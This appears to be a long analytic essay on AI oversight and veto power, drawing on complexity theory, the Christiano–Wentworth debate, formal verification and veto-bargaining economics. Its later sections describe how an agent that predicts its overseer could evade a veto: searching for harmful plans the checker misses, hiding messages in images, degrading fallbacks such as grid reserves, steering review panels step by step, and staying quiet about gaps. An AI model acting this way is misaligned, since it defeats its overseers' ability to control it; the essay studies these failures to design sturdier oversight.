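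It is harder to learn from mistaken vetoes than from mistaken forecasts. A forecaster who lowers a sales figure can compare it with actual sales a month later, while a judge who detains someone never finds out what that person would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues could estimate what detained people would have done only because other judges had released similar people. When an action could cause a disaster, nobody should let it go ahead just to find out whether a veto was necessary.

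## Is judging an action easier than producing it?

An overseer who can't risk waiting for an action's results has to judge the action in advance. Many AI researchers hope that an overseer weaker than the agent can do this, because checking an answer often takes much less work than producing one.

### P, NP and what they leave out

The best-known version of this idea comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computing different problems need. Lance Fortnow gives an example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. Suppose Meta asks an employee to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. There are too many groups of 300 to try them all, and nobody knows a significantly faster method. But checking a proposed list of 300 names only requires looking up 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 friendships.

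*P* is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check quickly. For example, the problem of whether a network contains *k* people who are all friends with each other is in NP, because a list of those *k* people is such a proof. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P. If so, whenever a computer can check answers quickly, it can also find them quickly.

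Most experts believe that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it. On 3 December 2026, Fortnow wrote that he didn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". A few days earlier, Anthropic had released a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, a similar statement about polynomials. Fortnow's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that this leaves P ≠ NP open because the proof concerns calculations that use only addition and multiplication, which may be much weaker than ordinary computing.

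Even a proof that P ≠ NP wouldn't show how hard checking and solving are in practice. Fortnow points out that existing programs might still solve the cases people care about. Conversely, P could equal NP and the algorithm could still be too slow to use.

The definition of NP also guarantees a short proof only when the answer is "yes". If no 300 people in the network are all friends with one another, there is no obvious list that would prove it. Most complexity theorists expect that for some problems in NP, a "no" has no proof that a computer can check quickly. An overseer asking whether an action will do serious harm may likewise find a "yes" much easier to confirm than a "no".

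### The halting example

AI alignment researcher John Wentworth objects that P ≠ NP gives little support to the general claim that verification is easier. By definition, NP contains only problems whose answers are easy to check, so the conjecture implies nothing about other problems.

His counterexample concerns programs that halt, or eventually stop. Writing one is trivial, since "print *hello* and stop" will do. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide for every program whether it halts. Suppose a program called CHECK always gave the right answer. A programmer could write a second program that feeds its own code to CHECK, then does the opposite of what CHECK predicts. The second program would run forever if CHECK predicted that it halts, and halt if CHECK predicted that it runs forever, so CHECK would be wrong in both cases.

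The example works because the writer can choose any program that halts, while the checker must judge any program it is given. When both face the same problem, checking doesn't have to be harder than solving, because a checker who can solve the problem can ignore the proposed answer and solve it independently. That is little help to an overseer, who can't solve the agent's problems and doesn't choose its proposals.

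Paul Christiano replied that an overseer doesn't have to decide every case. If you ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and get one that measures 6.0000001 inches, you would need very precise instruments to check it, but you can ask for a taller one. Likewise, if you ask for a program that halts and get one that halts only if it finds a contradiction in arithmetic, you can reject it.

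Wentworth answered that someone trying to deceive the overseer will look for a program that seems obviously fine. Rejecting doubtful programs doesn't help if the overseer sees no reason to doubt this one. Christiano expected that someone else could then point out the trick, and that the overseer would recognise it.

### Papers, software and fridges

Christiano thinks people's belief that verification is easier comes from their experience at work, not from complexity theory. Reviewing a paper takes less work than writing it. An engineer who couldn't build a new computer chip can still test it by running programs on it, and a physicist who couldn't have invented general relativity can still confirm that it fits the observations. Investigators often catch a fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it.

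Wentworth thinks these examples are a biased sample, because people mostly pay others to do work whose quality they can judge. AI's successes may be biased in the same way. AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, argues that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. If he is right, AI will tend to do best on tasks that are easy to check, so its successes there are little evidence of whether people could check its other work. Wei also gives cases where checking is harder than producing. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

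Reviewing also seems easy partly because reviewers are allowed to miss errors. Wentworth suggested that if missing an error in a paper were punishable by death, hardly anyone would consider themselves competent to review. Christiano answered that if making an error carried the same penalty, nobody would be competent to write papers either. He thought a meaningful chance of catching fraud was enough for people to delegate work.

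That may be enough for a company hiring an accountant, but an overseer trying to prevent a disaster needs a higher hit rate. Only about a third of large corporate frauds seem to come to light.

Christiano's stronger argument is that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out. For example, it is extremely hard to tell whether software has a security hole, but easy in practice to check a correct report of one. An overseer could therefore use other AI systems to look for holes. Christiano looked at some results of a contest for innocent-looking code that secretly misbehaves, and found that even laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly after an explanation.

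Wentworth thought this was weak evidence, because people would rarely notice the cases that fooled them. He also pointed to jury trials, where jurors often get the answer wrong even though lawyers can explain the flaws in each other's arguments.

For software, Christiano has the better argument. Someone who can't persuade the overseer that a security hole exists can demonstrate it by breaking into a test copy. A lawyer can't give a jury that kind of demonstration, and neither can someone who warns that a trade agreement will lead to war in ten years. A flag is easy to confirm if someone can demonstrate the harm safely or derive it in steps the overseer can follow. Otherwise, the overseer may have to make the same kind of forecast as the agent.

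Wentworth returned to the disagreement in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). He expects most things in his house, from the keyboard to the fridge, are worse than they should be in ways he hasn't noticed but would have paid to avoid. Since buyers don't notice these faults, companies have little reason to fix them. He thinks work that people delegate to AI will usually go wrong in the same way, because people won't know what to look for.

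When a commenter brought up P versus NP, Wentworth answered that he couldn't even write down a test for whether a fridge was the best one for his long-term values. Another commenter replied that choosing a fridge isn't a computational problem at all, because nobody can describe even a slow procedure that would solve it.

An overseer with a veto has an easier job than Wentworth's buyer, because you can refuse a fridge with bare wires without knowing which fridge is best. So the faults that buyers miss in household goods are better evidence against trusting a supplier to give you the best product than against having a veto.

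But buyers may also not know which dangers to look for. From around 1930, manufacturers filled fridges with chlorofluorocarbons, which seemed unusually safe because they weren't flammable and had low toxicity. An honest and careful safety inspector in 1935 would have approved these fridges, because chemists didn't warn until 1974 that the gases could destroy the ozone layer.

### Can people check an AI's most important plans?

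In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, called it a general principle that evaluation is easier than generation. For example, spectators can tell who is winning a match without being able to play well, and buyers can choose a smartphone without being able to make one. He accepted that cryptography has exceptions, since encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption.

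Leike wants AI systems to do alignment research, which he thinks people can evaluate more easily than produce. He described a series of levels. At level one, people can check the AI's work by themselves. At level two, they need help from an AI assistant, which they have trained only on tasks they can check alone. For example, if one AI writes a large program, the assistant could point out possible bugs, and a person could check each one.

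But as Leike said of such a program, "you might not find all the problems". People can reject the program once they confirm the bugs that the assistant reports, but approving it because the assistant reports no more is reasonable only if the assistant would have found any that remained. At higher levels, people can't directly check the assistant's work either, and Leike described knowing when to trust it as a core open problem.

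Yudkowsky denies that people could check the plans that matter most. His essay "AGI Ruin", on the website of MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Several of them concern what he calls a pivotal act, an action big enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. Items 28 to 30 make this argument:

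- An AI that is smarter than people in some domain will consider options they don't, and they can't foresee all the consequences of what it proposes.
- Its proposals take effect through the real world, which people don't fully understand, so they can't find out whether the consequences will be good by inspecting a proposal.
- A plan that people couldn't have made themselves depends on facts they don't know, so they can't work out everything it will do. If they could fully understand its effects, the AI would be much weaker than humans in that domain.

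He concludes that no plan for a pivotal act is both "humanly checkable" and safe to use once people have checked it. Elsewhere in the list he compares people to someone from the thirteenth century who sees the design of an air conditioner. Even from a correct design, this person wouldn't understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine depends on physics nobody knew then.

That person could still build the air conditioner and feel the cold air. People often test things they don't understand, and Christiano thinks experience with research and development in almost every field counts against Yudkowsky's claim. But an air conditioner can be tested safely, while a pivotal act may allow only one attempt. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for a large, irreversible plan in a field people understand poorly.

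His argument in item 30 is weaker if the agent can explain the facts its plan depends on. A mathematician can follow a proof that relies on an idea they would never have had. A plan that depends on how proteins behave or how voters will react is harder to judge, because the overseer would also have to test those claims.

All three items are also about knowing *all* the consequences of a plan. An overseer who can't foresee everything a plan will do may still notice one disastrous consequence, which is reason enough to veto it. So Yudkowsky's items are a much better argument against relying on clearances than against relying on flags.

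### One program, two questions

Suppose an agent writes a program that receives messages over the internet and reserves 256 bytes of memory for each one. A reviewer reports that a certain 300-byte message makes the program write the last 44 bytes over other data, which lets an attacker take control of the computer. The overseer can confirm this by running a copy of the program on an isolated machine, sending it the message and seeing what happens. This might take ten minutes and doesn't require understanding the code.

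Suppose nobody has reported a hole and the overseer has to certify that there isn't one. There are 256³⁰⁰ possible messages of 300 bytes, a number with 723 digits, so the overseer can't try them all. If one message in a million triggers a fault, 10,000 random tests will miss it about 99 per cent of the time. If the fault appears only when a message begins with one particular 16-byte code, random tests will practically never find it. An agent could deliberately choose a fault like that to keep the hole from being found.

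Let H(*x*) mean that message *x* causes harm. The two judgements are then

flag: H(*x*) is true for at least one *x*

clearance: H(*x*) is false for every *x*.

One example proves the flag, but no number of harmless examples proves the clearance unless they cover every case.

An overseer can sometimes check many cases at once by reasoning. If a program discards every message longer than 256 bytes, no long message can overwrite other data. With formal verification, a programmer writes such a requirement in a mathematical language, and a computer checks a proof that the program meets it.

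But the proof covers only that requirement. A program that never writes outside its memory might still reveal a password through the time it takes to reply. Wentworth thinks describing in a formal language everything he wants from a contractor's code would take at least as much work as writing the code. He also expects a good security expert would distrust the proof's assumptions.

Mathematicians have made the same mistake when checking each other's proofs by hand. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Experts accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood produced a map on which Kempe's method fails. They could then see the error by applying the method to that map.

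### When nobody has flagged or cleared an action

Often nobody will have either found a flaw in an action or shown that it is safe. An overseer could then follow a *flag rule*, which allows any action nobody has shown to be harmful, or a *clearance rule*, which blocks any action nobody has shown to be safe.

When the overseer allows an action under the flag rule, it acts as if the action were safe, even though nobody has established that it is. The overseer therefore still depends on the harder task that the rule seems to spare it.

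Suppose an agent writes 1,000 programs, of which 20 have a serious security hole. Reviewers find and demonstrate the holes in 12 of these. They can also prove that 300 of the 980 sound programs are safe, but the other 680 are too complicated to prove safe. The overseer gains 1 for each sound program it allows and loses *L* for each faulty one.

| Rule | Sound programs allowed | Faulty programs allowed | Total value |
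|---|---|---|---|
| No veto | 980 | 20 | 980 − 20*L* |
| Flag rule | 980 | 8 | 980 − 8*L* |
| Clearance rule | 300 | 0 | 300 |

The flag rule always does better than no veto here, because it stops 12 faulty programs and no sound ones. The clearance rule stops every faulty program, but also 69 per cent of the sound ones, so it does better than the flag rule only if *L* is more than 85. If *L* is 10, the flag rule is worth 900 and the clearance rule 300. If *L* is 1,000, the flag rule loses 7,020, which is worse than forbidding everything.

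These figures assume that every clearance is correct. If reviewers wrongly clear one faulty program, the clearance rule is worth 300 − *L*. It then beats the flag rule only when *L* is above about 97, and it loses money when *L* is above 300.

Christiano's practice of sending back doubtful programs is a clearance rule. It may sacrifice less value over time, because the agent can learn to write programs simple enough to pass. But a plan that only a much better predictor could devise may have no simple version, so the rule can sacrifice the most value when the agent's ability would be most useful.

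In his essay, Yudkowsky objects to relying on such restrictions because of what he calls the "safe-but-useless" tradeoff. An AI that does nothing dangerous doesn't prevent someone else from building a dangerous one. If he is right about that threat, blocking a plan that hasn't been cleared isn't a harmless fallback.

### Mathematics as the favourable case

In July 2026, Anthropic's AI system Claude Fable helped disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. It was that if such a map always gives different outputs for two different inputs that are sufficiently close together, it does so for any two different inputs, however far apart.

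Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, sets out a map from three numbers to three numbers that breaks this rule. The first of its three outputs is

(1 + *z*₁*z*₂)³*z*₃ + *z*₂²(1 + *z*₁*z*₂)(4 + 3*z*₁*z*₂).

For the input (0, 0, −1/4) this is −1/4. For the input (1, −3/2, 13/2), *z*₁*z*₂ is −3/2, so the output is

(−1/2)³ × 13/2 + 9/4 × (−1/2) × (−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4.

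The other two outputs are 0 for both inputs, so two different inputs give the same result. The one remaining calculation is the map's Jacobian determinant, which is −2 everywhere, so the map meets the conjecture's condition.

Tao, a mathematician, calls this "an extremely quick verification". Finding the map was much harder. By his count, 1,299 equations have to hold at once, while a general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. He thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to succeed.

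*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) also confirms the result by computer, using the proof software Isabelle, and extends it to every number of dimensions above three. The paper makes no claim about two dimensions, where the conjecture is still open.

The counterexample was easy to check, as one would expect of a flag. The Riemann hypothesis is more like a clearance, because it states that infinitely many solutions of a certain equation all lie on one line. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line proof of it. He wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independently written checker accepted the whole proof in less than 28 minutes.

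This clearance was easy to check because it came with a proof, and the checker didn't need to understand why the proof worked. More capable AI can also make such proofs much less work to write. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), Thomas Hales says the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years of human labour. In 2026, AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. A stronger agent can therefore sometimes be easier to check than a weaker one, if the overseer can insist on a formal proof.

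But a computer that checks a proof can't check whether the theorem is the one people meant. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the mathematics blog Xena, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is at least 3. Xena's Lean version looks right, but it allows the numbers to be 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a properly written statement even though it is false.

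People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A true statement weaker than the intended one is more dangerous, because its proof will pass. Xena describes a large collection of mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, including 290 theorems with Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code had passed could easily have assumed so.

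Checking a theorem's statement can be a large task in itself. In one AI-generated proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famous theorem in algebra, about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem means. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the most complicated definitions.

Experts had already vetted the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities report using two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

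No library contains an agreed definition of "this action will do no serious harm", but an overseer can still rule out a particular harm that is easy to define. Suppose the trader now proposes to buy $100 million of shares with the bank's own money, without borrowing. The shares can't fall below zero, so the bank can lose at most $100 million on them, and it has $150 million of capital. The risk officer can therefore be sure, without predicting the price, that this trade alone won't use up the bank's capital. But the calculation doesn't show whether the trade is legal or whether the bank will need the cash next week.

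### How the two claims differ

"Verification is easier than generation" and "a veto does not require outpredicting" are separate claims, and either can be true without the other. The first is about how much work two tasks take. The second is about what counts as success for an overseer, which is a better outcome rather than a better forecast.

Suppose an agent that runs a power grid searches millions of plans for one that will get a city through a hot evening. An overseer can check any plan against a given level of demand with one simulation, so verifying a plan is much easier than finding one. But if the agent shares the overseer's goals and has already run the same simulation, they can disagree only about how much electricity people will use, which the agent forecasts better. The veto will then help only if the overseer can outpredict the agent about demand.

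Judging an action can also be harder than producing it. Writing a program that halts is easy, but deciding whether any given program halts is impossible in general. An overseer could still veto every program that contains a loop without a fixed limit or a function that can call itself. Any program that passes this test will halt, provided its basic steps always finish. The agent may be far better at predicting which of the vetoed programs would have halted, and perhaps nearly all of them would have. The veto is still useful if a program that never halts would do enough damage to outweigh the loss of the useful programs the overseer blocks.

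## What changes when the agent knows what will be vetoed?

Suppose the bank's risk officer forbids any trade that would lose more than the bank's $150 million of capital if share prices fell by 10 per cent. The trader knows this rule, so he proposes to sell options instead of borrowing $2 billion to buy shares. The bank would collect a fee today and pay out $40 million for every percentage point that prices fell beyond 15 per cent. A 10 per cent fall would cost nothing, so the rule allows the trade. A 20 per cent fall would cost $200 million, and the bank would fail.

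The same rule might have caught nearly every dangerous trade that people proposed without thinking about it. The earlier formula for a veto's value assumed proposals like these, which don't depend on whether anyone can veto them. But an agent that can predict the overseer may choose its proposals to get past the veto.

### Searching for a plan that passes

Take an overseer who catches each harmful plan with probability 0.99, independently of the others. An agent that proposes one such plan without looking further gets it through 1 per cent of the time. But if the agent can think of *n* harmful plans and work out which of them the overseer would miss, the chance that it finds at least one is

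1 − 0.99ⁿ.

If an overseer has a 99 per cent chance of catching each bad plan, independently of the others, an agent that knows what will be vetoed has a 50 per cent chance of finding one that gets through among 69 plans, and a 99.3 per cent chance among 500. Raising the overseer's hit rate to 99.9 per cent cuts the agent's chance with 500 plans to 39 per cent, but with 5,000 plans it is 99.3 per cent again. When the overseer becomes ten times less likely to miss a plan, the agent needs to search about ten times as many to have the same chance.

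The independence assumption matters a lot here. If the 500 plans are variations on one idea and the overseer recognises the idea, it will catch them all, so the agent's chances depend on how many really different plans it can find. But an agent doesn't have to search blindly. The trader went straight to losses beyond 10 per cent because he knew the officer's rule didn't cover them.

The overseer in this example still catches 99 per cent of harmful plans that nobody selected for how they would look to it, such as ordinary mistakes. But the agent selects from the 1 per cent that the overseer misses, so the overseer catches none of the harmful plans the agent chooses.

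Ordinary tests may not reveal the problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they reason about, gives two reasons. An adversary does not want to start manipulating until the tests are over, and a system's search may not find harmful plans of this kind until the search is powerful enough.

How much the search matters also depends on what the agent wants. Suppose it has 500 harmful plans and 500 harmless ones, and the overseer allows all the harmless plans and misses about five of the harmful ones. An agent that prefers harmful plans will almost certainly find one that passes, while an agent that picks at random from the 505 or so that pass has only a 1 per cent chance of picking a harmful one. If the agent shares the overseer's goals, it will propose harmful plans only by mistake, and the measured hit rate is a fair guide. An agent can be dangerous without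 wanting harm for its own sake, as the trader was when he only wanted a bonus.

The agent also has to predict the overseer well. Suppose the overseer would pass 10 of 1,000 harmful plans. If the agent correctly identifies 90 per cent of those 10, but wrongly expects 10 per cent of the other 990 to pass, it has 108 plans to choose from, of which 9 would pass. If it proposes one of the 108 at random, its chance of success is about 8 per cent. That is about eight times its chance if it chose from all 1,000, but the overseer would still catch about 92 per cent of the plans proposed this way.

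An agent that may keep trying doesn't need to predict which plans will be vetoed, because it can submit harmful plans until the overseer misses one. An overseer who vetoes a plainly harmful plan and then considers the next is giving the agent its 500 attempts, so it makes sense to stop the agent after the first plainly harmful one.

### Forbidding one bad plan at a time

Another natural response is to add each bad plan to a list of forbidden ones. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* tells a story about an AI whose goal is to make people happy. Its programmers discover that it plans to give people heroin, and they forbid this. The AI turns to cocaine, then to inventing a drug that isn't on the list, then to paying humans to administer heroin. When the programmers block these too, it plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. After one more ban, it goes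 back to helping landladies with the rubbish, and everything seems fine. Later it becomes too capable for anyone to edit against its will, and it thinks of altering people's brains directly.

Arbital predicts this pattern when the agent searches for whatever achieves its goal, the possible actions are too varied to list, and people can't state exactly what they value. The pattern doesn't arise in noughts and crosses, where you can forbid the centre square and check that none of the other eight serves the same purpose. When there are too many actions to check, Arbital recommends listing the kinds of plan that are allowed and forbidding the rest.

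### The overseer as the price

How good would an overseer have to be to withstand this kind of search? Arbital's *Informed oversight* gives a condition for an overseer who scores an agent's actions when the agent tries to get the highest score. Let U(*y*) be how good action *y* really is for the overseer, and V(*y*) the overseer's score. The score has to be an efficient estimate of U(*y*) relative to the agent, which means that

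E_A[U(*y*) − V(*y*)] = 0 for every action *y*,

where E_A is the agent's expectation given everything it knows. The agent then can't find an action that it expects the overseer to have overrated. As far as it can tell, the action with the best score is also the best action.

Because efficiency is relative to an observer, oversight that is adequate for one agent may be inadequate for a cleverer one.

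A veto needs only half of the condition. If the agent expects a plan to pass, it must also expect the plan to be no worse for the overseer than the fallback. Wrongly blocking a good plan loses the plan's benefits but gives the agent nothing to exploit. An overseer who forbids everything meets this weaker condition. So does a risk officer who is worried only about the bank's capital and allows a single $100 million purchase of shares without borrowing. Neither has to predict prices better than the trader. An overseer whose forecasts are much worse than the agent's can be impossible to exploit, but will reject many good plans.

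When the agent knows what will be vetoed, the comparison with the stock market is reversed. In the usual version, the AI is like the share price and people are like investors who can't find its errors. Here the veto rule is like the price, and the agent is like a trader looking for errors in it. If a dealer promises to sell any of 500 shares at fixed prices, and five of those prices are too low, a good trader will buy those five. The dealer will lose money on them even though 99 per cent of the prices were right. So the overseer's veto rule has to be efficient relative to an agent that predicts better, whereas the pessimistic argument supposed that the overseer had to beat an efficient system.

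An agent that finds a gap in a veto rule gains by keeping quiet about it, whereas traders correct errors in a share price. The overseer may learn of the gap only when the harm becomes visible.

### Knowing something the overseer doesn't

Even an overseer who is smarter than the agent can fail to meet the condition, because the agent may have thought of something the overseer hasn't. One of Arbital's examples is a Sudoku puzzle, which must have many solutions for the example to work. The overseer wants part of a correct solution, so the agent solves the whole puzzle and hands over some of the squares. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but most of the overseer's solutions won't match the agent's, so it is hard to tell whether these squares belong to any solution.

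In another example, the overseer wants pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages. The agent can hide a message in a picture so that the overseer can't detect it. The overseer then has to give pictures with and without messages the same score, so the agent loses nothing by including one.

Paul Christiano pointed out in a comment that these two examples differ. The agent can settle the Sudoku case by showing the rest of its solution. There may be a short proof that a picture contains a message, but even an honest agent has no short proof that a picture contains none. This is again the difference between a flag and a clearance, and here the agent may be the only one who could raise the flag. Christiano asked, "how do you elicit the negative arguments?"

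Arbital suggests letting the overseer see the agent's thoughts as well as its action, so that it can use everything the agent knows. But the overseer would need to understand something about how the agent thinks. For overseers who can't look inside the agent, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that for some language models, no efficient filter can tell prompts designed to cause harm from harmless ones.

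In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano later tried to define how well informed an overseer must be. Roughly, it must know enough that anyone who learned both its opinion and the agent's should always adopt the overseer's. If the overseer puts the chance of harm at 1 per cent and the agent puts it at 20 per cent, you should believe 1 per cent, because the overseer has already taken account of whatever led the agent to its estimate.

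Christiano saw that selection could undermine this. Someone who searches through many systems may find one that tricks the overseer, even if any particular one would probably fail. He therefore applied the definition to the whole process, including the selection. For the agent with 500 plans, the overseer would have to be better informed than the entire search, which is far more demanding than judging the one plan it produced. He listed several practical methods that might meet his definition, including debates between AI systems with a human judge, but thought that none plausibly would without additional mechanisms.

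### What a predictable veto is worth

Economists have studied a simpler case in which the overseer understands every proposal perfectly but the proposer knows exactly what will pass. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) consider an "agenda setter", an official such as a school superintendent who proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject.

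Suppose the budget will be $2 million if the voters reject the superintendent's proposal. The deciding voter would like $5 million, and the superintendent would like $10 million. If the voter minds a budget that is too high as much as one that is too low by the same amount, any budget from $2 million to $8 million is at least as good for the voter as the fallback. The superintendent therefore proposes $8 million, and the voter, who is indifferent, accepts. The result is $3 million from the voter's ideal, the same distance as the fallback, so an informed veto guarantees the voter an outcome as good as the fallback but no better.

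With fallback *q* below the voter's ideal *v*, the highest budget that passes is 2*v* − *q*. A better fallback therefore leaves the superintendent less to gain:

| Fallback | Proposal | Distance from the voter's ideal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 |

Romer and Rosenthal point out that most voters may be better off if the superintendent can raise some tax without their approval, because a "no" vote then no longer leaves the schools with nothing.

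A later change to Oregon's school budget rules provided a test. Before 1987, the fallback for school districts was often zero or very low. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" set it at no less than the previous year's spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter* that the safety net sharply limited officials' ability to get large budgets approved by threatening voters with the fallback.

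In this model the law fixes the fallback, but an AI agent might be able to change it. An agent that runs a power grid could let reserves run low before making its proposal, so that a veto would cause a blackout. The overseer would then accept plans it would have vetoed the day before.

The superintendent's power also depends on predicting the voter. Suppose the superintendent thinks the voter's ideal budget is equally likely to be 4 or 5. A voter whose ideal is 4 will accept at most 6. A proposal of 8 passes only if the ideal is 5, and otherwise the budget is 2, so the average is 5. A proposal of 6 is sure to pass. A superintendent who wants the largest average budget will therefore propose 6, and a voter whose ideal is 5 gets a budget 1 away from it instead of 3.

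*Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020) shows that a proposer may have to concede much more when he is unsure what the veto-holder will accept. Under some conditions, his best strategy is to let the veto-holder choose any option between the fallback and his own ideal, and she then often gets exactly what she wants. An overseer loses this advantage if the agent learns to predict her decisions, even if her judgement is as good as before.

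A committee can be worse off than a single veto-holder. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with four policies and three voters, who decide by majority.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setter | w | x | y | z |
| Voter 1 | z | w | x | y |
| Voter 2 | x | y | z | w |
| Voter 3 | y | z | w | x |

The current policy is z. The setter first proposes y, which voters 2 and 3 prefer to z. Then she proposes x, which voters 1 and 2 prefer to y, and finally w, which voters 1 and 3 prefer to x. The setter now has her favourite policy, although all three voters prefer z to it. Voters who foresee all this still end up with w if the setter has three rounds and can adapt each proposal to the previous vote.

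If voter 1 had held a veto, nothing would have replaced z. An agent that can predict a panel of reviewers might lead the panel through a similar series of steps. That is a reason to let each reviewer block a plan alone, although this will produce more false alarms.

### Approving what you can't judge

Voters do worse still when they aren't sure what a proposal contains. If they can't tell a budget of 8 from a budget of 10, the superintendent has no reason to stop at 8. Lupia (1992) shows that under some conditions, any such uncertainty leaves voters choosing between the existing policy and the setter's favourite.

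*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains why someone in this position may approve nearly everything. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, a subordinate investigates some projects and recommends one to his boss, who can overrule him. Her favourite project would bring her a gain of *B*, and his favourite would bring her α*B* on average, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well their interests match. If she has learned nothing about the projects, she approves his recommendation, because approving it is worth α*B* to her and rejecting it is worth nothing.

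Let *B* be 10 and α be 0.3, and suppose the subordinate always knows which project he prefers, while the boss has time to inform herself in only one case out of ten. She gains 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7 on average, before subtracting anything for her effort. She could overrule him every time, but he makes nine decisions out of ten. Aghion and Tirole note that a boss with too many activities to supervise loses control in this way. An overseer who has to review a fast agent's work could easily be in the same position.

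The boss approves so readily because the model assumes that a project the subordinate likes won't leave her worse off than no project at all. Aghion and Tirole mention in a footnote that if one of the projects would harm her, she can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate shows that his proposal isn't the harmful one. This works only if he can give her evidence she can verify.

Economists disagree about whether a less informed boss should keep a veto. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, finds that keeping one usually leaves her worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. This finding gives little support for giving up a veto over AI, because the most worrying agents are the ones with extreme conflicts of interest. Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, replies that a veto beats delegation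 at any feasible level of conflict if it makes the subordinate drop low-quality projects he would otherwise propose.

A veto can therefore be useful even if the overseer never uses it. But an overseer who has had nothing to veto for a year can't tell from this alone whether the agent has given up on harmful plans or has learned which ones will pass.

### Making the overseer harder to exploit

Like the boss who demands evidence, an overseer could require the agent to explain every plan and veto any plan it explains poorly. This assumes that good plans have explanations the overseer can check, which was true of the Sudoku solution but not of the cat picture.

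It is also hard to reward an agent for explaining plans honestly. Saunders's *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* discusses Christiano's idea of adding a bonus for informative explanations to the overseer's score. A good explanation can lower that score, and the bonus then has to exceed the loss. If a bad plan scores 8 while the overseer misunderstands it and 0 once the overseer understands it, the agent will explain it properly only for a bonus of more than 8. But Christiano noticed that with large bonuses, the agent may start choosing actions because there is a lot to explain about them.

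Other AI systems could help the overseer look for flaws. If a second checker also catches 99 per cent of harmful plans and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, only one harmful plan in 10,000 gets past both. An agent with 500 harmful plans then has about a 5 per cent chance of finding one that does. But if the second checker overlooks the same plans as the first, the agent's chance is still 99.3 per cent. This approach also assumes that the checker reports the flaws it finds, and a checker that shares the agent's goals might not report them.

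The overseer can also make its vetoes harder to predict by choosing reviewers at random. For example, it might have ten reviewers who each independently miss 1 per cent of harmful plans, and pick one at random after the agent has submitted its plan. An agent with 500 harmful plans to choose from can probably find one that two of the ten would miss, but will rarely find one that three would miss. Its chance of getting a harmful plan through is therefore about 20 per cent, compared with 99 per cent against a single known reviewer. That is still far too high if the plan would be disastrous. Asking all ten reviewers and letting any of them veto would almost eliminate the risk, but takes ten times as much work.

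Rare checks can also work by deterrence. Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* proposes deterring forbidden actions with a small chance of detection. If a hidden violation is worth 10 to the agent and the overseer detects one in 1,000, the penalty must exceed 9,990 to make violations unattractive. Saunders assumes that the overseer can describe a set of hints that always includes at least one that would expose the concealment, and that the agent correctly understands how the penalties work. The agent must also expect to be around to suffer the penalty and care about it. Deterrence is therefore weakest against the worst plans, those that would put the agent beyond anyone's control, because the agent would not expect to be penalized if they succeeded.

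The remaining possibility is to build agents that don't search for plans that exploit the overseer. *Embedded Agency* describes quantilizers, which are agents that choose at random among reasonably good options instead of taking the best. An agent that picks at random from the best tenth of a set of plans is at most ten times as likely to pick a harmful one as an agent that picks at random from the whole set. This keeps the risk low if harmful plans are rare in the whole set, but it gives up some of the benefit of an agent that can find the best plan.

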